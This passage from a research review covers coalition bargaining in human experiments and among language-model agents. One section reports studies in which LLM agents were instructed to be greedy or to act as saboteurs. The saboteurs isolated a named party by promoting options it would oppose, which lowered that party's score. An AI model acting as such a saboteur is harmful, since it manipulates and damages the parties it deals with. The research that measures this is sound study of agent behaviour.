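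| Seven, unanimity | 57% | 18% | 4.0 | 1.28 | 67% |

The theory predicts that going from three parties to seven barely reduces the proposer's share. Among real people, the share fell by more than a third under majority rule and by about half under unanimity. An equal share falls even faster, so the proposer's share still rose as a multiple of it. The proposer's lead over the average member of the group also rose slightly, from about 10 to 12.5 points out of 100 under majority rule and from about 3.5 to 4.7 under unanimity. The theory predicts a constant lead of 75 points under majority rule and 50 under unanimity. Larger groups therefore made proposers bolder relative to the others, but from a very low starting point.

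Equal splits explain most of the gap between theory and behaviour. Under unanimity in groups of three, more than two thirds of proposers asked for 33% or 34%. In groups of seven, nearly two thirds asked for 14–16%. Under majority rule, proposers commonly either divided the money equally among everyone or divided it equally among a bare majority and gave the rest little or nothing. The most common demands were 50% in groups of three and 25% in groups of seven, which are the equal shares within coalitions of two and four.

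As people gained experience, they moved from equal splits among the whole group towards equal splits within a bare majority. In the first game with groups of three, about two thirds of proposals under majority rule were roughly equal three-way splits. By the last five games, that share had fallen to a third, and half of the proposals were for a coalition of two. In groups of seven, coalitions of four were twice as common in the last game as in the first.

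A proposer's share, as a multiple of an equal share, can rise with group size even when the proposer gets no more than its coalition partners. A proposer who splits everything evenly within a bare majority gets 1.5 times an equal share in a group of three, 1.75 times in a group of seven, and close to twice an equal share in a very large group. The multiple rises because the coalition excludes a larger fraction of the group, from a third to nearly a half. This growing exclusion probably explains some of the growth that Miller and Vanberg measured under majority rule. It can't explain the rise under unanimity, where almost every proposal gave everyone a significant share.

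Proposals in the larger groups also failed more often. Each failure halved the money, so in the first round alone, groups of three lost an average of about 6% of the total under majority rule and 13% under unanimity. Groups of seven lost about 12.5% under majority rule and 16.5% under unanimity. The effect of group size was statistically clear, but the effect of requiring unanimity was less clear once Miller and Vanberg accounted for having only two sessions for each combination of size and rule.

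Miller and Vanberg found little sign that people vote more aggressively in large groups or under unanimity. They had expected both, because a single no is less likely to be decisive in a large group, and a stubborn voter can hold out for more under unanimity. Among voters who got a positive offer below an equal share, between 51% and 57% accepted it in three of the four conditions. The acceptance rate was 75% in groups of seven that needed unanimity, where Miller and Vanberg had expected the toughest voters. They attribute the failures instead to the larger number of people who had to agree, the many voters who rejected less than an equal share, and the higher demands of proposers in large groups.

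The votes also weren't independent. In groups of seven that required unanimity, 91% of voters accepted a typical proposal. If each of the six voters had decided separately with that probability, only 57% of proposals would have passed, but 67% did. People tend to accept or reject the same proposals because an equal split looks acceptable to everyone. So when the proposer uses a focal point, a large group is easier to satisfy than it would be if its members voted independently.

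Voters limit how much of the difference between 25% and the theoretical 79% a capable agent could capture as proposer in a group of seven. Human voters were less likely to accept a proposal the more it gave the proposer, even when their own share was the same. To get the theoretical share, a proposer would have needed three people to accept about 7% each. Experiments with people can't show whether language-model agents would accept such offers from one another.

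### When the group can keep its agenda setter

In all of these experiments, chance decides who proposes, whereas the chair of a real committee often stays in place as long as a majority supports them. In *Persistence of power*, Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) tested what difference this makes. Groups of three New York University students divided 200 tokens in each of a series of rounds, with a 70% chance of another round after each one. If a proposal failed, that round's tokens shrank by 20% and a random draw picked a new proposer. The players could send each other public or private messages before each proposal.

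In one version of the game, a random draw also picked the setter at the start of each new round. In the other, a setter who had passed a proposal stayed on if a majority voted to keep them. If players ignore past rounds, the theory predicts that this vote changes nothing. A setter would take 147 tokens, give 53 to one partner, and then lose the vote, because both of the other players would rather have a chance at the 147.

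In 91.7% of cases, experienced players had the same setter for all four of the rounds that every group played. When a random draw decided the setter, this happened in 8.8% of cases. The first setter earned an average of 355 tokens over those rounds, compared with 265 in the version with random draws. An equal share would have been 267.

Setters stayed in power by being reliable partners. Those who formed a coalition of two and remained in charge chose the same partner again 89.6% of the time, usually for the same number of tokens. In more than half of these coalitions, the partners split the tokens equally. This arrangement can be attractive to both. With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts 3.33 rounds on average, so a setter who keeps 100 tokens in every round can expect 333. A setter who takes 147 at once and then loses the position can expect about 302, counting an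 average share of the later rounds. The partner also does better by keeping the setter than by taking a one-in-three chance of replacing them, as long as the arrangement lasts.

Players sustain the arrangement by remembering how the previous setter treated them and responding in kind. In the version with random draws, when a player whom the previous setter had excluded became setter and formed a coalition of two, they left out the previous setter 83.3% of the time. Former partners who became setter invited the old setter into their coalition 81.8% of the time.

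A coalition of two was much more likely when the setter received a private message that lobbied for the sender's own share, and less likely when someone publicly appealed to fairness. The effect of talking on proposal power therefore depends on the kind of message. Private offers help the setter find a partner, while a public appeal can make an equal division among all three the focal point. Groups playing under identical rules still reached quite different outcomes. In the version where setters could stay on, 31% of outcomes were equal splits between two players, 27% were equal splits among all three, 26% were unequal splits between two, and 16% were unequal splits that included everyone.

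The first setter in each group got the position by chance and kept an advantage from round to round without being any better at bargaining, so a lasting advantage isn't by itself evidence of skill. A more capable agent could benefit from the same mechanism if it were better at winning the first vote or choosing a loyal partner, but the experiment didn't vary ability.

It also covered only groups of three, and the arrangement may be harder to sustain in larger ones. A setter who splits evenly within a bare majority has one partner in a group of three, two in a group of five and four in a group of nine. Each additional partner reduces what the setter gets from staying in power. With the same 20% loss from a failed vote, a setter in a group of three who expects more than 2.4 rounds does better by splitting evenly every round than by taking the theoretical maximum once and then losing the position.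 The threshold rises to 3.6 rounds in a group of five and 6 in a group of nine. A setter could also keep more than an even share, as long as the partners accept it. How much they would accept depends on how easily the setter could replace them and how easily they could form a coalition without the setter.

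## Who gets into a coalition, and when the strong are left out

To stay in power, an agenda setter needs partners who prefer it to the alternatives. Under majority rule, those partners usually have alternatives, and they may prefer to deal with each other and leave a strong party out.

### No place in a coalition is secure

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members. It is empty when three or more parties divide 100 points by majority rule. For a division to be in the core, the members of every majority would need to have all 100 points between them already, because otherwise they could vote to share all 100 among themselves.

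With three parties, adding up this requirement for the three pairs counts each party twice, so the parties would need at least 150 points in total. Five parties that decide by three votes would need about 167 points, and nine that decide by five votes would need 180. Five parties that decide by four votes would still need 125. The total needed falls to 100 only under unanimity, where every division that uses all the points is in the core if the fallback payoffs are zero.

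An empty core means that no party's place in a coalition is secure, but it doesn't determine which coalition will form. That depends partly on how much a proposer has to offer each partner, which is at least the partner's continuation value, or what it expects to get if the vote fails. A party that expects to do well in that case has to be offered more, so the others may exclude it because of its strength.

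### Two weak players against a strong one

The sociologist Theodore Caplow (1956) suggested an early form of this idea, based on control rather than price. As Shenoy (1978) explains in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, Caplow assumed that the three members of a group differ in strength, that a stronger member can control a weaker one, and that each member wants to control as many of the others as possible. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

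Suppose A has a strength of 3, and B and C have 2 each. If B joins A, the two can control C, but A can control B. If B joins C instead, the two can control A, and neither can control the other. Caplow therefore predicted that B and C would unite. He also predicted that if A, B and C had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, C, the weakest, would join either A or B.

Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff (1957) tested these predictions with a simple board game. As Vinacke and Gullickson (1963) describe it in *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions*, the experimenter rolls a die, and all three players move at once by the number rolled times their own weight. Two players can form a coalition, which moves by their combined weight, if they agree on how to divide the 100-point prize. They can't break the agreement later. Since everyone moves on the same roll, the heaviest player or coalition always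 wins.

Shelly reports the results of 90 games for each set of weights in *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions*.

| Weights of A, B and C | A and B | A and C | B and C | No coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33 | 17 | 30 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 13 | 12 | 64 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 20 | 59 | 2 |

When players A, B and C had weights of 4, 3 and 2, A joined only 29 of the 88 coalitions, while C joined 79. B and C had a good reason to form some coalition, because A would win if nobody did, but either could have joined A instead. In two other versions of the game, A outweighed B and C combined, so no coalition could beat A. Players formed no coalition in about two thirds of those games.

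In this experiment, though, A's weight of 4 gave A little real power. Any two players could beat the third, so once it was clear that a coalition would form, all three were in the same position. The psychologists Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood argued that players saw differences in power that didn't exist. Shelly describes a later experiment in which Vinacke and several co-authors explained this to the players. The explanation didn't make the three pairs equally common overall, but the players who understood it best did form them more evenly. Those players may therefore have been the least likely to exclude someone for merely looking strong.

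Other experiments found that players don't always avoid the strong. In one by Preston, players who allied with the weaker of their two opponents scored higher, but most began by choosing the stronger. Competitive players kept doing so, while cooperative players eventually moved towards weaker partners.

Some groups also prefer not to exclude anyone. Vinacke and Gullickson compared groups of different ages playing with weights of 4, 3 and 2. Among male college students, 93% of groups formed a coalition of two in all three games. Among children aged seven or eight, only two of ten groups of boys and one of ten groups of girls did so. The children more often agreed to a three-way tie or failed to form a coalition.

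### Equal shares and proportional shares

A heavier weight could still put partners off if they expected the prize to be divided by weight. The sociologist William Gamson called this rule the parity norm. He predicted that people would prefer the winning coalition with the fewest total resources. The table shows how each pair would divide 100 points if the weights were 4, 3 and 2.

| Coalition | A's share | B's share | C's share |
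|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 57 | 43 | – |
| A and C | 67 | – | 33 |
| B and C | – | 60 | 40 |

B and C are each other's best partner. A would also prefer C, but C gets more from B. If every pair split the prize equally, each partner would get 50 and nobody would have a financial reason to avoid A.

The rule people expect for dividing the prize can therefore also determine who gets into the coalition. According to Kline, studies of groups with three unequal players had found two patterns. In one, the two weaker players unite and divide the payoff in proportion to their resources. In the other, all three pairs are equally likely to form, and whichever pair forms splits the payoff equally. We would expect these patterns if the groups had settled on different focal points.

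A proportional division helps a strong party once it is in a coalition, but may not make up for being left out. If the 88 coalitions in the game with weights of 4, 3 and 2 had all divided the prize by weight, A would have averaged 21 points, compared with 45 for B and 34 for C.

Shelly tested whether the expected division of the prize explains who gets excluded. Forty groups of three played a version of the board game in which they couldn't see or talk to each other and chose partners by pulling switches. Half the groups had to split the prize equally within any coalition, and the other half had to divide it by weight. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players united in 25 of the 40 games, and the division rule made no significant difference. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it suggests that the larger share the strongest player would take isn't the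 only reason people avoid that player. They may also see the strongest player as their main rival.

The economist Reinhard Selten used equal division differently, to set lower bounds on what the stronger members of a coalition will accept. Suppose A and B could earn 100 points together, and A and C only 80. A could get 50 from an equal split with B, so A has a reason to refuse less than 50 from C. If A insists on 50, C gets at most 30, so equal division can influence an agreement that is itself unequal.

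### What extra chances to propose are worth

Strength in the board game was mostly illusory. A party that gets to propose more often has a real advantage, but the others can still cancel it by choosing each other as partners.

Suppose A, B and C divide 100 points by majority rule, and the total doesn't shrink with delay. A proposes half the time, and B and C each propose a quarter of the time. Let A have continuation value a, and let B and C each have continuation value b. Suppose B and C always choose each other when they propose.

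A then gets points only by proposing. It buys one vote for b and keeps the rest, so

a = ½(100 − b).

B keeps 100 − b when it proposes, which is a quarter of the time. It gets b when C proposes, which is another quarter. When A proposes, it chooses B half the time, so B gets b in a further quarter of cases. Therefore

b = ¼(100 − b) + ¼b + ¼b = 25 + ¼b.

This gives b = 33⅓, and so a is also 33⅓. A proposes twice as often as B or C but earns no more on average, because it gets 66⅔ points half the time and nothing otherwise. B and C have no reason to change partners, because they would have to offer A exactly as many points for its vote as they offer each other.

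If A proposes 60% of the time and the others 20% each, A's average rises to about 43 points, and B and C get about 29 each. A must now be offered more points than B or C to vote yes, so B and C always choose each other as partners and leave A out whenever it isn't the proposer. If A's probability of proposing, p, is at least ½, its average is 100p/(2 − p). If p is lower, B and C choose A just often enough to keep everyone's average at 33⅓.

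Under unanimity, nobody can exclude A. Suppose one round of delay destroys 10% of the value and A again proposes half the time. A can expect 50 points, and B and C 25 each. When A proposes, it has to give each of the others 90% of 25, or 22.5, and keeps 55. When someone else proposes, A gets 90% of 50, or 45, so its average is 50. Each party's average share equals its chance of proposing, however small the loss from delay. If delay destroys no value, the equations no longer determine the shares.

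| A's chance of proposing | A's average under majority rule | A's average under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 50% | 33 | 50 |
| 60% | 43 | 60 |
| 80% | 67 | 80 |

In the previous section, majority rule gave more power to whoever proposed in a given round. Here, a party that proposes more often than the others does better under unanimity, because the others can't leave it out when they propose.

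The majority-rule calculation also applies to larger groups. If A's opponents are identical, A has to offer half of them enough points to win their votes, whatever the size of the group. A's average is therefore still 100p/(2 − p), as long as this is more than an equal share, which requires p to be above 2/(n + 1) in a group of n parties. This threshold is 1/2 for three parties, 1/3 for five and 1/5 for nine. A party in a large group can therefore propose almost twice as often as the average member and still average no more than an equal share. But a party that proposes half the time averages 33 points in all three group sizes, which is an equal share among three parties and three times an equal share among nine.

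Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, analysed a general version of this game in which parties can differ in patience and in how often they propose. If the parties ignore the history of the bargaining, their equilibrium payoffs are unique. Eraslan also proved that when parties are equally patient, a higher chance of proposing never lowers a party's payoff, though it may not raise it.

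That changes if the bargaining has a deadline. An experiment in *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining* used a two-round game in which the three players had a 36%, 33% and 31% chance of proposing. If delay doesn't shrink the 100 points and everyone gets zero when both rounds fail, whoever proposes in the second round can take everything. Before that round, the players therefore expect 36, 33 and 31 points. In the first round, the player with the 36% chance would need the largest share to agree, so nobody chooses them as a partner. The player with the 31% chance would accept the smallest share, so both of the others choose them. The three players can expect about 25, 33 and 42 points overall, so the player least likely to propose does best.

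### When players can't tell who is weak

To exclude a strong party, the others must work out who is strong, which can be difficult even in a group of three. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* with three legislators, Alice, Bob and Carol, who make proposals in that order and decide by majority vote. If all three proposals fail, each legislator receives a fallback payoff.

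Suppose their fallbacks are 10 for Alice, 20 for Bob and 60 for Carol. In the third round, Carol, who has the strongest fallback, could offer Alice 10 for her vote and keep 90. Bob can foresee this, so in the second round he would offer Alice the same 10 and keep 90 himself. He would leave Carol with nothing, because she would reject anything less than the 90 she expects in the third round. Alice can foresee this too. In the first round, she can take all 100 points with Carol's vote, because Carol will get nothing if the proposal fails.

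Agranov and colleagues tested how well people follow this kind of reasoning, using students at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) and at Caltech, where average maths scores are higher. Groups of three played games of one, two or three rounds. In the three-round game, all the fallbacks were zero and players knew one round ahead who would propose next. The fallbacks in the shorter games roughly matched what players should expect from the later rounds of the three-round game, so players had less to work out themselves.

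In the one-round game, one of the proposer's two possible partners had a fallback of 5% of the prize and the other had 90%, so the weak partner was obvious. In the two-round game, the player with the 90% fallback was the weak partner, because the second proposer would leave them out. In all three games, theory predicted that the first proposer would keep at least 95%.

The table shows behaviour in the second half of each session, after players had gained experience. An offer counts as an equal split if the shares within the coalition differ by no more than 5% of the prize. The last two columns for the three-round games cover cases where someone else was due to propose next.

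| Students and length of game | First proposer's average share of accepted offers | Offers to a single partner that went to the weaker one | All offers that were equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, one round | 70% | 100% | 15% |
| Caltech, two rounds | 60% | 88% | 25% |
| Caltech, three rounds | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| UCI, one round | 61% | 99% | 14% |
| UCI, two rounds | 50% | 35% | 51% |
| UCI, three rounds | 43% | 54% | 83% |

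Proposers in the one-round games were quite willing to exploit a weak partner. In longer games, they had more trouble identifying the weak partner and moved towards equal splits. In the two-round games, most UCI proposers who chose a single partner chose the stronger one, apparently because they looked at the fallbacks instead of who would propose next.

In the one-round games, voters at both universities decided according to their own share and the strength of their position, and inequality made no significant difference. In the three-round games, voters were less likely to accept an unequal offer, even if their own share was the same. Fairness therefore seems to have mattered more when players were unsure how strong they were.

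Equal splits were often sensible given how people voted. Agranov and colleagues estimate that the proposer's best offer at Caltech was to keep 76% in the one-round game, 69% in the two-round game and 53% in the three-round game. The figures at UCI were 73%, 59% and 51%.

A proposer can offer an equal split without being generous. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 points, and the proposer thinks the least a partner will accept is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. An offer of x points then passes with probability x/100. If the proposer gets nothing after a failed vote, its average payoff is x(100 − x)/100, which is highest when x is 50. If it expects 20 points after a failed vote, its best offer falls to 40.

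In a group of five, the same uncertainty about the others' demands can lead a proposer to include more partners than necessary. If the proposer splits 100 points equally with two partners, both have to accept, and the proposer averages only 3.7 points. If the proposer instead offers 22 points to each of three partners and keeps 34, the proposal passes when at least two of them accept, and the proposer's average rises to 4.2.

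### Whether more skilled agents would see through the complexity

The Caltech students moved towards equal splits more slowly than the UCI students, so analytical skill probably helps. Language-model agents that can work backwards from the last round might do better still. But this is an inference, because Agranov and colleagues compared groups of students from two universities and didn't test what happens when one player is more skilled than the others.

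Their estimates do suggest that one skilled proposer would gain little from a group that votes as these students did. In the three-round games where someone else would propose next, the best possible offer would have earned an average of 46% of the prize at Caltech and 44% at UCI. The students' actual offers were worth about 90% of that, so knowing exactly how the others voted would have added only about 4% of the prize. Knowing that a partner is weak doesn't help a skilled proposer if the partner doesn't know it and rejects a low offer.

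If all the agents were skilled, the weak partner would know it was weak and accept almost nothing. Outcomes would be closer to the theory, and the first proposer would take most of the prize, but because of its position, since all the agents would be equally skilled. Skilled agents would also be better at recognising which party has a high continuation value and leaving it out of the coalition. A stronger agent therefore can't count on doing better against more skilled opponents.

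### When a strong party keeps its advantage

A strong party is most likely to keep its advantage if it is indispensable, if the weaker parties can't coordinate against it or can't tell that it is strong, or if every party must consent.

Murnighan and Roth (1980), in *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, studied groups of three to seven players in which one player owned a right shoe and each of the others owned a left shoe. A pair was worth 100 points and single shoes were worth nothing, so no coalition could earn anything without the owner of the right shoe. The 250 participants, all male students, made written offers over a series of rounds.

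The indispensable player, who owned the right shoe, received an average of 62.8 points in groups of three and 87.1 in groups of seven. Larger groups therefore came closer to the core, which gives this player everything. Adding players gave the owner of the right shoe more potential partners and made it harder for the others to hold out together.

Communication among the other players reduced the indispensable player's advantage. In groups of seven, the indispensable player averaged 95.4 points when players could exchange only offers, and 78.8 when they could also send messages. That player's share rose over the rounds when there were no messages, but didn't rise significantly when there were.

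The weaker parties can also struggle to coordinate when the strong party isn't strictly necessary. Oliver (2014), in *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, studied a game in which the weak players either compete to ally with the strong player or all unite to exclude them. Suppose a group of four divides 100 points. If the three weak players unite and split the points equally, each gets 33⅓. The strong player can break up their coalition by offering one of them 34, and keep 66. In a group of eight, the seven weak players would get about 14 each, so the strong player could offer one of them 15 and keep 85. The larger the group, the less the strong player has to offer. Under ordinary majority rule, by contrast, the weaker parties don't all have to stay together.

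A strong party can also get into a coalition if the others mistake it for a weak one, as often happened in the two-round games at UCI. So it may benefit from hiding how well it expects to do if the vote fails. This contradicts the usual advice to emphasise a good fallback, which makes more sense when nobody can leave the party out.

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, compared how a high fallback payoff affects a player under the two voting rules. Three players divided 100 tokens. Each time a proposal failed, there was a one-in-three chance that the talks would end and everyone would get their fallback payoff. In one version, player A's fallback was 60 tokens and B's and C's were zero.

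Under unanimity, theory predicts the Nash solution, which is about 73 for A and 13 each for B and C. Under majority rule, solving the value equations as before gives A only 25, and B and C 37.5 each. Because A has a good fallback, it needs about 37 tokens to vote for a proposal, while B and C each need only 25, so B and C choose each other as partners. A would be better off if the talks broke down, but it can't stop the other two from agreeing.

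In the experiment, the player with the highest fallback did best under unanimity, and the others were significantly more likely to leave that player out under majority rule. The exclusion didn't always lower the player's average payoff, and the disadvantage was statistically significant only in the version with a fallback of 60. Under unanimity, proposals failed very often, especially when players had different fallbacks.

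In all these games, the total is the same whoever joins the coalition. A party that increases the total may be worth including even if it demands a larger share for its vote. In the model in *Equality in legislative bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2023), a coalition's total is the sum of what its members can produce. More productive members expect higher payoffs, but others still choose them as partners more often.

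*Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) describes the general rule that a proposer chooses the coalition whose total most exceeds the combined amount its members require to agree. Suppose B and C can share 100 points, but either of them could share 120 with A. If B is the proposer, it does better by choosing A as long as A requires less than 20 points more than C would. But if most of the total doesn't depend on who joins, a coalition can leave out a productive member. A more capable agent may therefore be an attractive partner if it increases what a coalition can earn, but may not be if it is only better at claiming a larger share.

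## How language-model agents form coalitions in experiments

If a proposal needs only a majority, theory predicts that the agenda setter will win just enough votes and leave the other parties out. If everyone has a veto, it predicts that the setter will look for a plan that everyone prefers to the fallback. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found that language-model agents fit the first prediction much better than the second.

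In each game, three copies of the same model bargained on behalf of three groups. Ali told each copy to earn as much as it could for the group it represented. The copy that acted as agenda setter chose the plan for the final vote. If that plan failed, every group received its fallback payoff.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 18 games under both voting rules, with a menu of eight plans. In six games the groups' interests coincided, and the agents always passed the plan that was best for everyone. In the other 12 they conflicted, but one plan left all three groups better off than the fallback. The setter made an opening offer, the other two made counteroffers, and the setter then chose the final plan. Ali ran this last step twice in each of these 12 games, with and without the messages that came with the counteroffers, which gave 24 votes under each rule.

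| Voting rule | Passed at one group's expense | Passed with all three gaining | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 2 | 22 |

Majority rule led to exclusion in most of these games. A unanimity rule prevented exclusion, but in 22 of 24 cases all three groups ended up with their fallbacks although a compromise that was better for everyone was available. These failures began before the vote, as the other two representatives never suggested the compromise in their 24 counteroffers and the setter offered it only twice.

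Ali later replayed the 12 conflict games up to the setter's final choice under unanimity, but told the setter, GPT-4.1, how many groups would gain from each plan and instructed it to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses. With this help, GPT-4.1 proposed the compromise nine times, compared with once under the standard instructions.

### A request that rarely reached the vote

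Ali then ran 60 new games under a unanimity rule with Qwen3-Next-80B and a simpler menu of four plans. The setter's favourite plan always hurt one group. Before the setter chose, that group's representative publicly asked for a different plan. The payoffs in one game were as follows:

| Plan | Setter's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
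| Setter's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The setter offered its favourite plan, worth 77 points to its own group. The requesting representative voted no because its group would have lost nine points, so the setter's group got 41 points instead of the 57 available from the other compromise. Offering the 77-point plan would have made sense only if there was at least a 44% chance that the requesting representative would accept a loss. In the 60 games, representatives voted against all 83 offers that would have reduced their groups' points, and all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed.

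The requested plan is also the Nash bargaining solution among these options. The product of the three parties' gains is 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880, compared with 16 × 5 × 8 = 640 for the other compromise.

In each game, two copies of the setter made separate offers. Both were reminded that the plan needed three votes, but only one saw the counts in the last column. Setters reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 6 of 60 games without the counts and 31 of 60 with them. Choosing a plan at random would put a mutually beneficial one to the vote half the time, so setters did far worse than chance without the counts and about as well as chance with them. Offering whatever the other party had requested would have put a mutually beneficial plan to the vote in all 60 games.

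The setters could already see every payoff, so the counts gave them no new information. The counts may have led them to think about how the others would vote, or may just have made the plans marked "3" stand out. Ali notes that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the setters' choices favour the second. With the counts, they chose the requested plan 17 times and the compromise that gave their own group more only 14 times. A setter that had worked out the votes and wanted the most for its own group would always have chosen the compromise.

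This is also evidence about default proposals. Without the counts, setters took up the other party's request in only 4 of 60 games. A clear public proposal that would have benefited everyone had little influence when its author didn't control the ballot.

The experiment provides less evidence about voting. The voters saw their own payoff next to their fallback, and Ali used the 80-billion-parameter model only after it had rejected every losing offer in a screening test, so the competent voting partly reflects how the model was chosen. One model also played all three roles, so the agents didn't differ in capability. A stronger setter might have found the compromise, or been better at working out whom it could exclude under majority rule.

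### Six parties, two vetoes and one final proposer

An older game has more parties and a more detailed scenario, but gives one party most of the control. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six agents negotiate over a construction project. The agents had to settle five issues, including the project's location and the compensation for neighbouring cities, with 720 possible deals in all. Each agent knew only its own party's score for each option and the lowest total score its party would accept.

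The lead party, which wants to build the project, opens with a deal that the researchers supply. The agents then take 24 turns in random order, and the lead party makes the final proposal. That proposal passes if at least five parties get their minimum, including the lead party and the party that funds the project. Because these two have vetoes, only five coalitions can pass a deal: the full group and the four groups that leave out one of the other parties.

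Groups of GPT-4 agents instructed to compromise passed a deal in 81% of games, but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. About three in five successful deals therefore left one party below its minimum. By the original count, 43 of the 55 deals that could pass leave one party short, so choosing among them at random would exclude a party 78% of the time. GPT-4 did so less often, which suggests it had no strong tendency to exclude someone.

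Abdelnabi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. All-GPT-3.5 groups passed a deal in 20% of games. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 only in the lead party's role reduced the success rate from 81% to 50%, and everyone was worse off. Using GPT-3.5 instead for the parties that stood to benefit from the project reduced it to 62%. GPT-3.5 agents could also score lower than GPT-4 agents in the same roles.

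The roles stayed the same, so the difference comes from the models, but the weaker model's main problem was arithmetic. As the lead party, it often proposed deals that fell below its own minimum. These deals failed even when they suited everyone else, so a stronger agent would gain little from the mistake.

### Agents told to be greedy or to isolate someone

Abdelnabi and colleagues gave some agents less cooperative instructions. A greedy agent tried to maximise its own score while still reaching a deal. A saboteur preferred no deal, and its instructions suggested isolating one party by promoting options that party would oppose but others might support. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with two other models. The table shows the percentage of games in which a deal passed.

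| Instructions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Lead party is greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| One party without a veto is greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Saboteur chooses its own target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur has a named target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy lead party made agreement less likely with all three models. The other rows show no consistent effect. Each result comes from 20 games, so the apparent improvement from 55% to 80% is a difference of five games, which could easily be due to chance.

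In the original experiments, telling the saboteur which party to target reduced that party's score in the final deal. The attack worked especially well when the saboteur's interests matched those of the two veto holders. When the saboteur chose its own target, the other agents often ignored the saboteur and proposed deals closer to what the majority wanted.

Agents can therefore carry out a plan to isolate a party when told to, and having the right allies matters more than having many. These results don't show how often agents would think of such a plan themselves. The saboteurs were also trying to hurt another party, whereas an ordinary bargainer excludes someone only if it gains by doing so.

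### How much the six-party game tests bargaining

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to treat each successful deal as a coalition that the agents negotiated. First, the software counts a party as accepting any deal that meets the party's minimum, so the agents don't vote. Second, the other agents can affect the result only by persuading the lead party, and persuasion had little effect.

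García and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini play the lead party alone. It read the rules and its own scores, considered the supplied opening deal and immediately made a final proposal. The proposal succeeded in 90% of games, compared with 80% when six agents negotiated. The lead party can infer much of what it needs to know from the public description. For instance, an agent called the Environmental League will obviously want to protect wildlife. The success rate therefore mainly reflects how well one model can guess a compromise.

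Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the game was also a poor way to rank models. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a successful deal in the original game and three variants, all of which have a similar number of deals that could pass.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| Variant 1 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| Variant 2 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
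| Variant 3 | 55 | 0 | 80 |

Mistral-Small was far ahead of GPT-4o mini in the original game, but never succeeded in the third variant. Removing the prompt's instruction to infer what others wanted cut GPT-4o mini's success rate from 60% to 5% in one comparison, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed at 90%. Even the same model's success rate in the original game varied, from 55% in one reproduction to 80% in the other. A researcher who used only one game and prompt could easily mistake a model's success in that setup for a general advantage in group bargaining.

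Abdelnabi and colleagues also removed some parties while keeping everything else the same. The table shows how often the final deal satisfied all the remaining parties.

| Number of parties | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 4 | 81% | 38% | 20% |
| 5 | 66% | – | 10% |
| 6 | 33% | 17% | 8% |

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o mini. Adding a party leaves the list of possible deals unchanged but adds another minimum to satisfy, so the number of deals that suit everyone can only stay the same or fall. The agents may therefore bargain no worse in larger groups.

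GPT-4's success rate is 55 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's with three parties and 25 points higher with six, but the ratio of the two rates rises from about 2.6 to about 4. Each group ran on a single model, so the comparison shows which groups reach agreement but not whether a stronger agent gets a larger share of the surplus.

### Trading in groups of three

A trading game measures shares more directly, although it gives agents little control over whom they trade with. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns offering some chips of one colour for some of another. If both other players accepted, one of them,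 chosen at random, made the trade.

The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that estimate other players' values from the trades they accept or refuse, then make the offer with the highest expected gain. The table shows results for the version with three colours.

| Group | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | Proposer's average gain if others had accepted, rejected offers | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted offers |
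|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o groups earned about as much as groups of people, but their proposers kept much less. Bayesian agents asked for far more and had many offers refused, yet their groups earned the most. These agents accepted any trade that left them better off, so large trades could go through once a proposer found acceptable terms.

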